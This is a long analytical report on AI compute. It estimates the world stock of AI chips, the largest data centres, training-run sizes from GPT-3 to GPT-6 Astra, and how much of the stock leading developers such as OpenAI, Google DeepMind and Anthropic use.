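Four of the six sites had reached their forecast sizes by late November, though New Carlisle probably got there about four months late. Prometheus was still short of its October target. QTS Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites, so it cannot have opened at the expected size.

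Some of these opening dates are estimates. Oracle, the cloud company that owns the chips at Abilene, told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or about 764,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the last two as operational from 1 November, on the assumption that they took as long to finish as an earlier building. Its latest satellite image of the site is from July.

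### A ceiling on single-site training runs

Dividing the chips at the largest site by the operational stock gives an upper limit on the chip share of a training run at one site. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, those running in late November were the ones sold by late August, about 39 million H100e at the growth rate used earlier. Colossus 2 had 3.8% of them. Its share would be about 3% with no lag and almost 5% with a lag of two quarters.

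The ceiling, set by the largest site's share of the stock, has been rising. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had 470,000 H100e, or 2.9% of an operational stock of 16 million. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, the ceiling will rise by about a quarter each year.

An actual run is likely to stay well below it. The AI developer Anthropic and Cursor, which makes coding software, also use Colossus 2, so SpaceXAI does not have the whole site to itself. A site's chips may not all be on one network, and some have to serve users.

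Developers can get around the ceiling by linking sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a copy of the same model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes to the parameters. A long-distance link carries much less data than the network inside a building, so the sites must exchange changes less often or compress them, which can make training less effective. Epoch AI says that clusters spanning several campuses are uncommon and have been demonstrated only at scales smaller than the largest runs.

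OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, which together have about 2.2 million H100e. A training run across all three sites would have a chip share of almost 6%. But Microsoft also uses the Fairwater sites, so OpenAI could probably not use all of those chips at once.

### The longer record of AI supercomputers

Epoch AI's record starts in 2024. For earlier years, the main source is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published in April 2025. The paper covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each had to be on one campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. Its growth rates are based on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

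Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. By March 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 MW of power. It was more than 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019.

Companies owned 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems. Supercomputers had mostly been used for science, but few public budgets could keep up once companies began to make money from AI. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity and includes few of Google's chips, so the exact shares are uncertain,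 but missing data are unlikely to explain a shift this large.

Growth has probably been somewhat faster since the study, though these data do not prove it. Doubling every nine months from the 200,000 H100e of February 2025 would have given about 1.0 million in late November 2026. Colossus 2 had almost 50% more than that, which implies a doubling time of about 7.4 months. However, the study's trend covers the top ten systems, while the newer one covers only the largest site, whose buildings may not be on one network. The range of 2.3 to 5.1× a year also includes the study's 2.5×.

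The 20-million-H100e system the study projected for June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Reaching that performance from Colossus 2's present size requires growth of only about 2.1× a year. The power projection is also on course so far. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 2.8 GW in mid-2028. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW of IT power due in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling and other overheads.

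### Power for all the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once, which is about the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of chips of each model by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and losses. Actual consumption is lower because data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

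The 30 GW figure comes from the sales data, so it cannot be used to check them. It also depends heavily on the factor of 2.5. The site count uses a factor of 1.74 for servers and networks, usually multiplied by another 1.2 to 1.4 for the building, which gives 2.1 to 2.4. With those factors, the same chips would need 25 to 29 GW.

The site count offers a rough check on the sales figures. In late November 2026, the 99 listed sites had 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. By then the operational stock had grown by about 19 million H100e since the end-2025 sales total. At the efficiency of Abilene, where a building with 127,000 H100e needs 147 MW in all, the extra chips would need about 22 GW. The world total would then be 52 GW, and the listed sites would have 39% of it. This is a little below Epoch AI's 46% coverage but well within its interval, so the power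 and sales figures are roughly consistent.

### Chips waiting for installation

Part of the gap between the two counts comes from chips that companies have bought but not yet switched on. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering servers in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational in late September. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite imagery on 24 March 2026, but a post by Oracle on 22 April implied that they were not yet running. Epoch AI now dates their opening to late May. A building can therefore look finished in satellite imagery two months before its chips are running.

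Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, looks for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which indicate that the fans were turning. It allows three months to fill a completed building with servers.

By the end of March 2026, companies had sold roughly 26 million H100e, but the listed sites had only 5.2 million. Assuming chips take three months to install, the 6 million or so sold since the end of 2025 were not yet running. The remaining 15 million were running in smaller or older data centres, or at large sites that the database did not yet include.

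### Where the chips are

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* import-based shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. The older supercomputer data gave similar shares in May 2025, at about three quarters for the United States and 15% for China. The import figures are probably better, because the supercomputer data depend on what owners choose to publish. Neither method shows who uses the chips, since customers abroad can rent them over the internet.

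China's share would look larger if the stock were measured by power instead of computing capacity. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. That is 14% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the share of computing capacity at roughly 7% in mid-November, before Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2. Horinger is due to reach about 141,000 H100e in early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

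## The largest training runs and their share of the stock

In late November 2026, the largest data centre held about 4% of the world's operational AI chips. A training run at a single site can use no more than that share, and actual runs use less. Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so researchers estimate it from what they do reveal, such as the model's size, the amount of training data or the number of chips.

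### Two ways to estimate the size of a run

The first method counts operations. When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. This forward pass produces a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

run FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

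Tokens count each time the model trains on them. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only some of the parameters, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical future model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active. Using the total would overstate the computing power needed to train it 18-fold.

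The second method starts from the hardware:

run FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, recommends the first formula when there is enough information to use it, because the second usually requires a guess at utilization. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% in large distributed runs.

Both methods work for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The hardware figures come from *Training GPT-3 on One MI300X*, a machine-written web page and therefore a weak source, which lists 10,000 Nvidia V100s running for about 14 days. The V100's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion operations per second, so the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. At 30% utilization,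 the total is 4.5 × 10²³, over 40% more than the first method gives. The two results agree if utilization was 21%, which is low by current standards but believable for 2020.

Outsiders have to use the second method for GPT-4 because OpenAI never published the model's size. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At full speed for 95 days, those chips would have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 33%. Epoch's guide rates GPT-4 as "speculative", the lowest of three grades, with a nominal error of up to 31 times either way, though the real uncertainty is far smaller if the leak is genuine.

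When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the chips used to train it, test scores can give a rough estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against training FLOP for models whose FLOP it knows, then uses the curve to convert the other model's score into FLOP. When it tested the method on held-out models with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use the method for models trained to reason at length before answering, since their scores may depend differently on training compute.

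### Grok 4 and the runs of 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Grok 4 entry is probably out of date, because the same summary still lists New Carlisle as the largest data centre, which it has not been since May 2026.

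The Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $490 million at rental prices. It based this estimate on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and it says xAI's public statements are often vague. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours come to 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilization of 57%. That is above the usual range for 16-bit training, but it would be unremarkable if xAI had done much of the work in 8-bit. At 40% utilization, the total would be 3.5 × 10²⁶. An older Epoch AI list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would make Grok 4's total of 5 × 10²⁶ only slightly larger, despite the assumed scale-up. At least one of these two totals is probably wrong, but both are a few times 10²⁶.

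The best-documented candidate to have beaten it is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described it as OpenAI's first run on that many GPUs but declined to discuss the model's architecture.

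Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwell NVL72, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300. The text of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took his 100,000 to mean server racks, which cannot be right. At 72 GPUs each, 100,000 racks would hold 18 million H100e, nearly every AI chip running in the world at the time. 100,000 GPUs also fits the construction record at Stargate Abilene, where each building holds about 50,000 GPUs and the third and fourth buildings did not open until late May.

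OpenAI has not said how long the run took. *GPT 6*, a timeline of statements about the model, quotes its chief executive as saying on 12 March that training was under way in Abilene, a little less than six months before the release. A run of 120 days is a reasonable guess. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, it gives:

100,000 GPUs × 2,500 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A run of 60 days at 30% utilization would have used only 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit at 35% of the higher 8-bit peak, and used an average of 150,000 GPUs for 180 days as more buildings opened, the total would be 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Under the middle assumptions, Astra's training compute passed Grok 4's after 58 days, so Grok 4 very probably no longer holds the record.

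| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1 × 10²⁷ (4 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷) | 1.8× |

The record has probably grown more slowly than 5× a year recently. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, 100,000 of Astra's GPUs would have needed 370 days for a run that size, but the first building at Abilene had been fully open for less than a year. With 8-bit arithmetic, they would have needed about seven months. Astra could therefore be on the trend only if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic for a very long run or had far more than 100,000 GPUs for much of the run.

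The 5× figure can stay the same for some time despite this because it is an average since 2020, fitted to models that ranked among the five largest when they came out. Growth measured from GPT-3 is also slower than growth in that group because GPT-3 was far larger than most models of its year.

A larger run may have gone unannounced, but one at a single site could not have been enormously larger. New Carlisle had 690,000 H100e in March 2026. If all of them had trained one model for 120 days at the same utilization, the run would have used 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

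### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can make a training run bigger by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured the trend in each for large models released since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Part of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 33% |
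| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 27% |

The last column compares logarithms because the three rates multiply. Their product is 3.6× a year, somewhat below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. Many models lack a figure for at least one component, and for models with all three, the combined growth was 4.3× a year. Utilization also seems to have risen by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left utilization out.

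The sources of growth in the largest training runs have changed over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 run used 67 times as much computation as its GPT-3 run. The largest factor was duration, which rose almost sevenfold. The run also used 2.5 times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast, and better utilization contributed the remaining factor of 1.6. From GPT-4 to Astra, on the middle assumptions, the number of chips rose fourfold and the speed of each chip eightfold, while the run was only about a quarter longer.

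Longer runs cannot contribute growth forever. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier provides more computing time but commits the developer to older algorithms and older chips. If progress in the two raises the value of a run's computing at a continuous rate g, a run of length T has an effective size proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1 ÷ g, where g is the combined continuous rate at which algorithms and hardware improve. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and that hardware gets 1.35× better a year for the same money, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the rates, Epoch AI gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach the best length around May 2027, with an interval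 of August 2025 to September 2029.

The calculation assumes that a developer cannot change its starting choices, which is not quite true. Epoch AI thinks that engineers can add new chips during a run, so it leaves out the effect of growing budgets, which would otherwise favour waiting. Competition can also push developers towards shorter runs. The sensible maximum length is probably between half a year and a little over a year.

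Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which runs would reach around 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep training compute growing at the old pace only by adding chips faster.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

The largest training run does not always produce the best model, and in 2025 it did not. OpenAI had increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier.

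Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Developers then found ways to make post-training effective at a larger scale, which produced the first "reasoning models". Epoch AI estimates that these techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

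In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million. The exact ratio depends on the test, and Epoch AI offers it only as a rough guide. But the illustration shows why it was attractive to spend more on post-training, the smaller stage. Tripling a $2 million budget costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for a $200 million budget.

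OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required many more experiments and more high-quality training data for this stage than it had. Experiments on a large model are slower and more expensive because developers have to run it on the practice tasks. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, so waiting would have hurt OpenAI. OpenAI was short of hardware too. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of its GPUs for three months, which Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer would be "pretty irresponsible".

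The saving could not last long. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning-related post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that begins at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and could then grow only about as fast as the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports this prediction. If the estimate for Astra is about right and most of its compute went to pre-training, You was too cautious in not expecting a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

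GPT-4.5 also shows how far off an estimate based on test scores can be. Epoch AI's older list uses such an estimate to put its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's, but ten times GPT-4's, or 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is more credible. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the project aimed for a tenfold jump and had to combine several clusters because no single one had enough chips. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the higher figure comes to about $200 million, which matches the amount in Epoch AI's illustration.

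A smaller final run did not mean less computing overall. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also found that experiments used most of the company's computing in 2024.

### The share of the world's chips

The chip share requires only the number of chips in the run, their speed and the operational stock at the time. Utilization cancels out if the rest of the world's chips would have achieved the same. The year share is then:

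year share = chip share × days of training ÷ 365

This uses a year centred on the run, when the average stock is within about 5% of the stock in the middle.

The number format matters only for GPT-3, because the V100 has no fast 8-bit mode for training. The table therefore uses 16-bit speeds throughout. The V100's 16-bit peak is 12.6% of the H100's, so GPT-3's 10,000 V100s count as 1,260 H100e.

| Run | Chips (H100e) | Operational stock (H100e) | Days | Chip share (range) | Year share (range) |
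|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, spring 2020 | 1,260 | 0.12 million | 14 | 1.0% (0.7 to 3.3%) | 0.04% (0.03 to 0.12%) |
| GPT-4, mid-2022 | 7,900 | 0.81 million | 95 | 1.0% (0.7 to 3.1%) | 0.25% (0.2 to 0.8%) |
| Grok 4, first half of 2025 | 150,000 | 6.7 million | 68 | 2.2% (1.1 to 3.9%) | 0.4% (0.3 to 0.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, first half of 2026 | 253,000 | 20 million | 120 | 1.3% (1.0 to 2.4%) | 0.4% (0.2 to 1.2%) |

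The two early stock figures are the least certain. They start from the older study's estimate of Nvidia's stock at the end of 2022, 0.86 million H100e, and work backwards at its growth rate of 2.3× a year. They assume that Nvidia had 70% of the world total, as it did at the end of 2024. If Nvidia had only half, because Google already owned many TPUs, the shares fall to the lower ends of the ranges. The upper ends use the newer sales data, which include only 0.27 million Nvidia H100e at the end of 2022. Those data leave out every chip sold before 2022, so the upper ends are almost certainly too high.

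Grok 4's chip count is a compromise because Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 H100e in late 2024 to 200,000 from February 2025. Epoch AI's 246 million H100-hours correspond to 103 days on the smaller number or 51 days on the larger. The year share avoids this problem because the total chip-hours are the same either way. The stocks for Grok 4 and Astra assume a lag of one quarter between sale and use, and their ranges cover no lag and a lag of two quarters. The top of Grok 4's year-share range also allows for the possibility that xAI trained at an ordinary 40% utilization and so needed more chip-hours to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's ranges include the longer, shorter and larger runs considered earlier.

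Epoch AI's work on decentralized training provides a check on the table's figure for Grok 4. In the second half of 2025, Epoch estimated that all deployed AI chips had a combined speed of about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s and calculated that a cluster that fast could complete a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. That speed is an 8-bit peak, equal to 10 million H100e. By this calculation, Grok 4 would have used 1% of the stock's output over 100 days, or 0.27% over a year. The table's figure is higher because it uses the smaller stock of early 2025. With 10 million H100e, the table's method gives 0.28%.

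### Why the share has grown less than the trends suggest

If the largest runs had grown 5× a year and the stock 2.3×, the year share would have risen about 2.2× a year. Over the six years from GPT-3 to Astra, it would have risen a hundredfold, from 0.04% to around 4%. In the table, it rose only about elevenfold, to 0.4%.

Most of the gap arises because the record itself grew only about 3.8× a year between these two runs, measured from when training took place. The rest comes from utilization, which rose from 21% to an assumed 40%. Better utilization makes a run bigger without taking chips from anyone else. The yearly growth rates fit together like this:

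3.8× (run FLOP) ≈ 2.3× (stock) × 1.1× (utilization) × 1.5× (year share)

Nearly all of the rise in the year share comes from longer runs. Training time grew from 14 days to about 120, or 1.4× a year, while the chip share barely changed. The 120 days for Astra is a guess, but training time would still have grown 1.3× a year if the run took 60 days, or 1.5× if it took 180.

Epoch AI's analysis of run length gives two conflicting estimates of growth in the computing power used by frontier runs. The first is about 2.4× a year, which would keep the chip share nearly flat, since Nvidia's stock grows 2.3× a year. The second is 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3×. Epoch AI based it on 19 models with known training times, calculating how large each run would have been if the same hardware had worked for a full year. At 3.2×, the chip share would have risen about sevenfold in six years.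 The four runs in the table are much closer to a nearly flat share, though Grok 4 is somewhat above the others because xAI could devote most of a very large site to one model.

### Unclear boundaries and missing disclosures

These shares depend on what counts as part of a run. Epoch AI includes the pre-training of any earlier model used as the base, but records later fine-tuning separately and leaves out experiments. When a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the large model's own training belongs in the smaller one's total. OpenAI said other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and Brockman said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. If such supporting work used as much computing as the run itself, Astra's year share would double to about 0.8%.

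Developers also disclose less than they used to. In 2024, Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for a precise estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI could identify 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but it gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is mostly about test scores and safety, and the number of GPUs became public through a press briefing and an interview. Google or Anthropic could have completed a larger run in 2026 without outsiders being able to tell.

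Errors in the estimates of the early stock are unlikely to hide a large increase in the chip share. If there were fewer chips in 2020 and 2022 than the table assumes, GPT-3 and GPT-4 used a larger share of them, and the share has fallen since. The share could have risen sevenfold to Astra's 1.3% only if GPT-3 used under 0.2% of the chips of its time, which would require a stock more than five times the estimate.

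## How much of the stock each leading developer uses

Training GPT-6 Astra occupied roughly 1% of the world's operational AI chips, but OpenAI as a whole uses about 10%. It uses the rest of its chips to run experiments, train other models and answer users' questions. A developer's total limits how much larger its next training run can be without more chips.

### Owners and users

Most AI chips belong to companies that rent them out or divide them among several businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of that was in TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. An estimate based on customs records is about twice as high, so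 figures for China are still rough. Epoch AI thinks the most important other owners are the "neoclouds", newer and smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 MW of data-centre capacity in operation.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI therefore keeps separate datasets for owners and users. The Trainium chips at New Carlisle count as Amazon's in the owner dataset and as Anthropic's in the user dataset, so adding the two companies' figures would count them twice.

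Some chips are hard to assign to a user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and before 2026 OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and paid nothing for the chips. Under Anthropic's deals with its cloud partners, Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting, so it leaves Microsoft's chips out of OpenAI's total but includes the chips Anthropic pays for in Anthropic's. It estimates that this choice could change a developer's total by 10 to 25%.

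### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published figures for its capacity across several years, which it gave in units of power. It had about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

To convert these figures to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that they refer to IT power and that OpenAI keeps its rented chips for several years. Each year's added power then runs new chips, in about the same mix as Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 needs 1,453 watts and a GB200 needs 2,090, including servers and other IT equipment. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s, or 478 GB200s with a combined speed of about 1,210 H100e.

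In 2025, OpenAI added 1,300 MW. If a third of this went to Hopper chips and two thirds to Blackwells, the new chips came to:

433 MW × 688 + 867 MW × 1,210 ≈ 1.35 million H100e

Adding the 386,000 H100e from the end of 2024 brings the total to about 1.73 million. Epoch AI's full model, which also allows for rounding and other errors, gives 1.74 million. OpenAI's electrical power tripled each year, but its computing power roughly quadrupled because the newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

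The main doubt is whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power of whole sites, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it meant whole sites, which would lower the 2025 figure to just over 1 million H100e. OpenAI's spending suggests that it meant IT power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year at typical rental prices. The spending and power estimates agree less well for 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e, about 30% more than the power figure.

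### Five developers compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five developers that probably had the most at the end of 2025. The figures for 2024 come from the explorer's documentation. The last column assumes an operational stock of 16 million H100e, based on an installation delay of one quarter.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of operational stock, end of 2025 |
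|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Total | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

OpenAI almost certainly had more than Anthropic, but DeepMind may well have had more than either.

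With a delay of two quarters, the operational stock falls to 12 million H100e, and the five developers' combined share is about 47%. This share includes an adjustment to the figures for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI calculates from the chips their parent companies own, because a longer delay means that fewer of those chips were running. Dividing the unadjusted total by the smaller stock gives 51%, which overstates the change. The same adjustment with no delay gives about 36%. The five developers therefore probably used between a third and a half of the operational stock, which fits Epoch AI's view in May 2026 that they had less than half.

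The five developers' computing power grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the total for all chips sold worldwide tripled, so their share of that total rose from 22% to 31%.

### Why Google DeepMind and Meta are hardest to estimate

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are at the two Colossus sites, and SpaceX has published many of the chip counts. The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it is based on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, and a competitor may not be a neutral source. The memo said Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for Anthropic's other chips. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, though it reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid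 growth late in the year could explain the difference. New Carlisle alone had 470,000 H100e, so a total of about a million is plausible.

For DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the problem is different. Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips the parent companies own but not of how they divide them up. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud. But the cloud business includes companies that use DeepMind's Gemini models, and the other half includes search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

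3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Either percentage could easily be off by 15 points or more. Google's accounts somewhat support a high figure. The company spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development, and Google's own chips are cheaper to use than rented Nvidia GPUs. On the other hand, SemiAnalysis attributed about 40% of all Google's capacity to DeepMind's training work alone. If the cloud business used half, only a tenth would remain for search, advertising and consumers' use of Gemini, which seems too little.

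Meta owned 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. The company said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but later that year it hired heavily for its AI lab and promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Analysts estimate the lab's share at around half. Epoch AI uses 52%, with an interval of 33 to 81%, and adds about 100,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have rented from cloud companies.

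### What the rest of the stock does

Under the one-quarter assumption, the five developers left almost 10 million H100e for everyone else at the end of 2025. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements to show people, are probably one of the largest uses. Many now use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Meta has trained them on thousands of GPUs. Meta credits its AI recommendations with much of a 30% increase in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram, so it has good reason to keep using many of its chips for recommendations.

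The DeepMind and Meta estimates imply that Google's internal uses outside DeepMind take roughly 0.7 million H100e and Meta's uses outside its AI lab roughly 0.8 million, together nearly a tenth of the operational stock. Chinese companies' 5% adds another 0.8 million, some of which trains and runs leading open models. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

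About 7 million H100e remain, and there is no good breakdown of their use. Epoch AI suggests that many belong to smaller developers or run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use. Others are used for image and video generation or for biology. Epoch AI also lists national laboratories, businesses with their own AI systems, and "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support to build up domestic computing power. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies, not governments, seem to own most of the chips. Amazon and Microsoft also have AI labs, and outsiders know little about how much computing power they use.

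Long-term contracts cover much of this capacity, so a leading developer cannot simply take it over. But a developer that offers enough money can persuade an owner to rent to it instead, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually use most of the stock.

### From a company's chips to one training run

A developer uses most of its research computing for work other than the final training runs of released models. This work includes running experiments, generating training data with existing models, and training models it never releases.

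OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so research took 60%. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research still took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took less than a third.

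Final runs are harder to separate from the rest of research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separated them for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. They estimated the FLOP of each model the Chinese companies had released, converted it to GPU-hours using a likely range of utilization, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because a company pays for training before it releases the model, they compared each period's spending with models released a quarter later.

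| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
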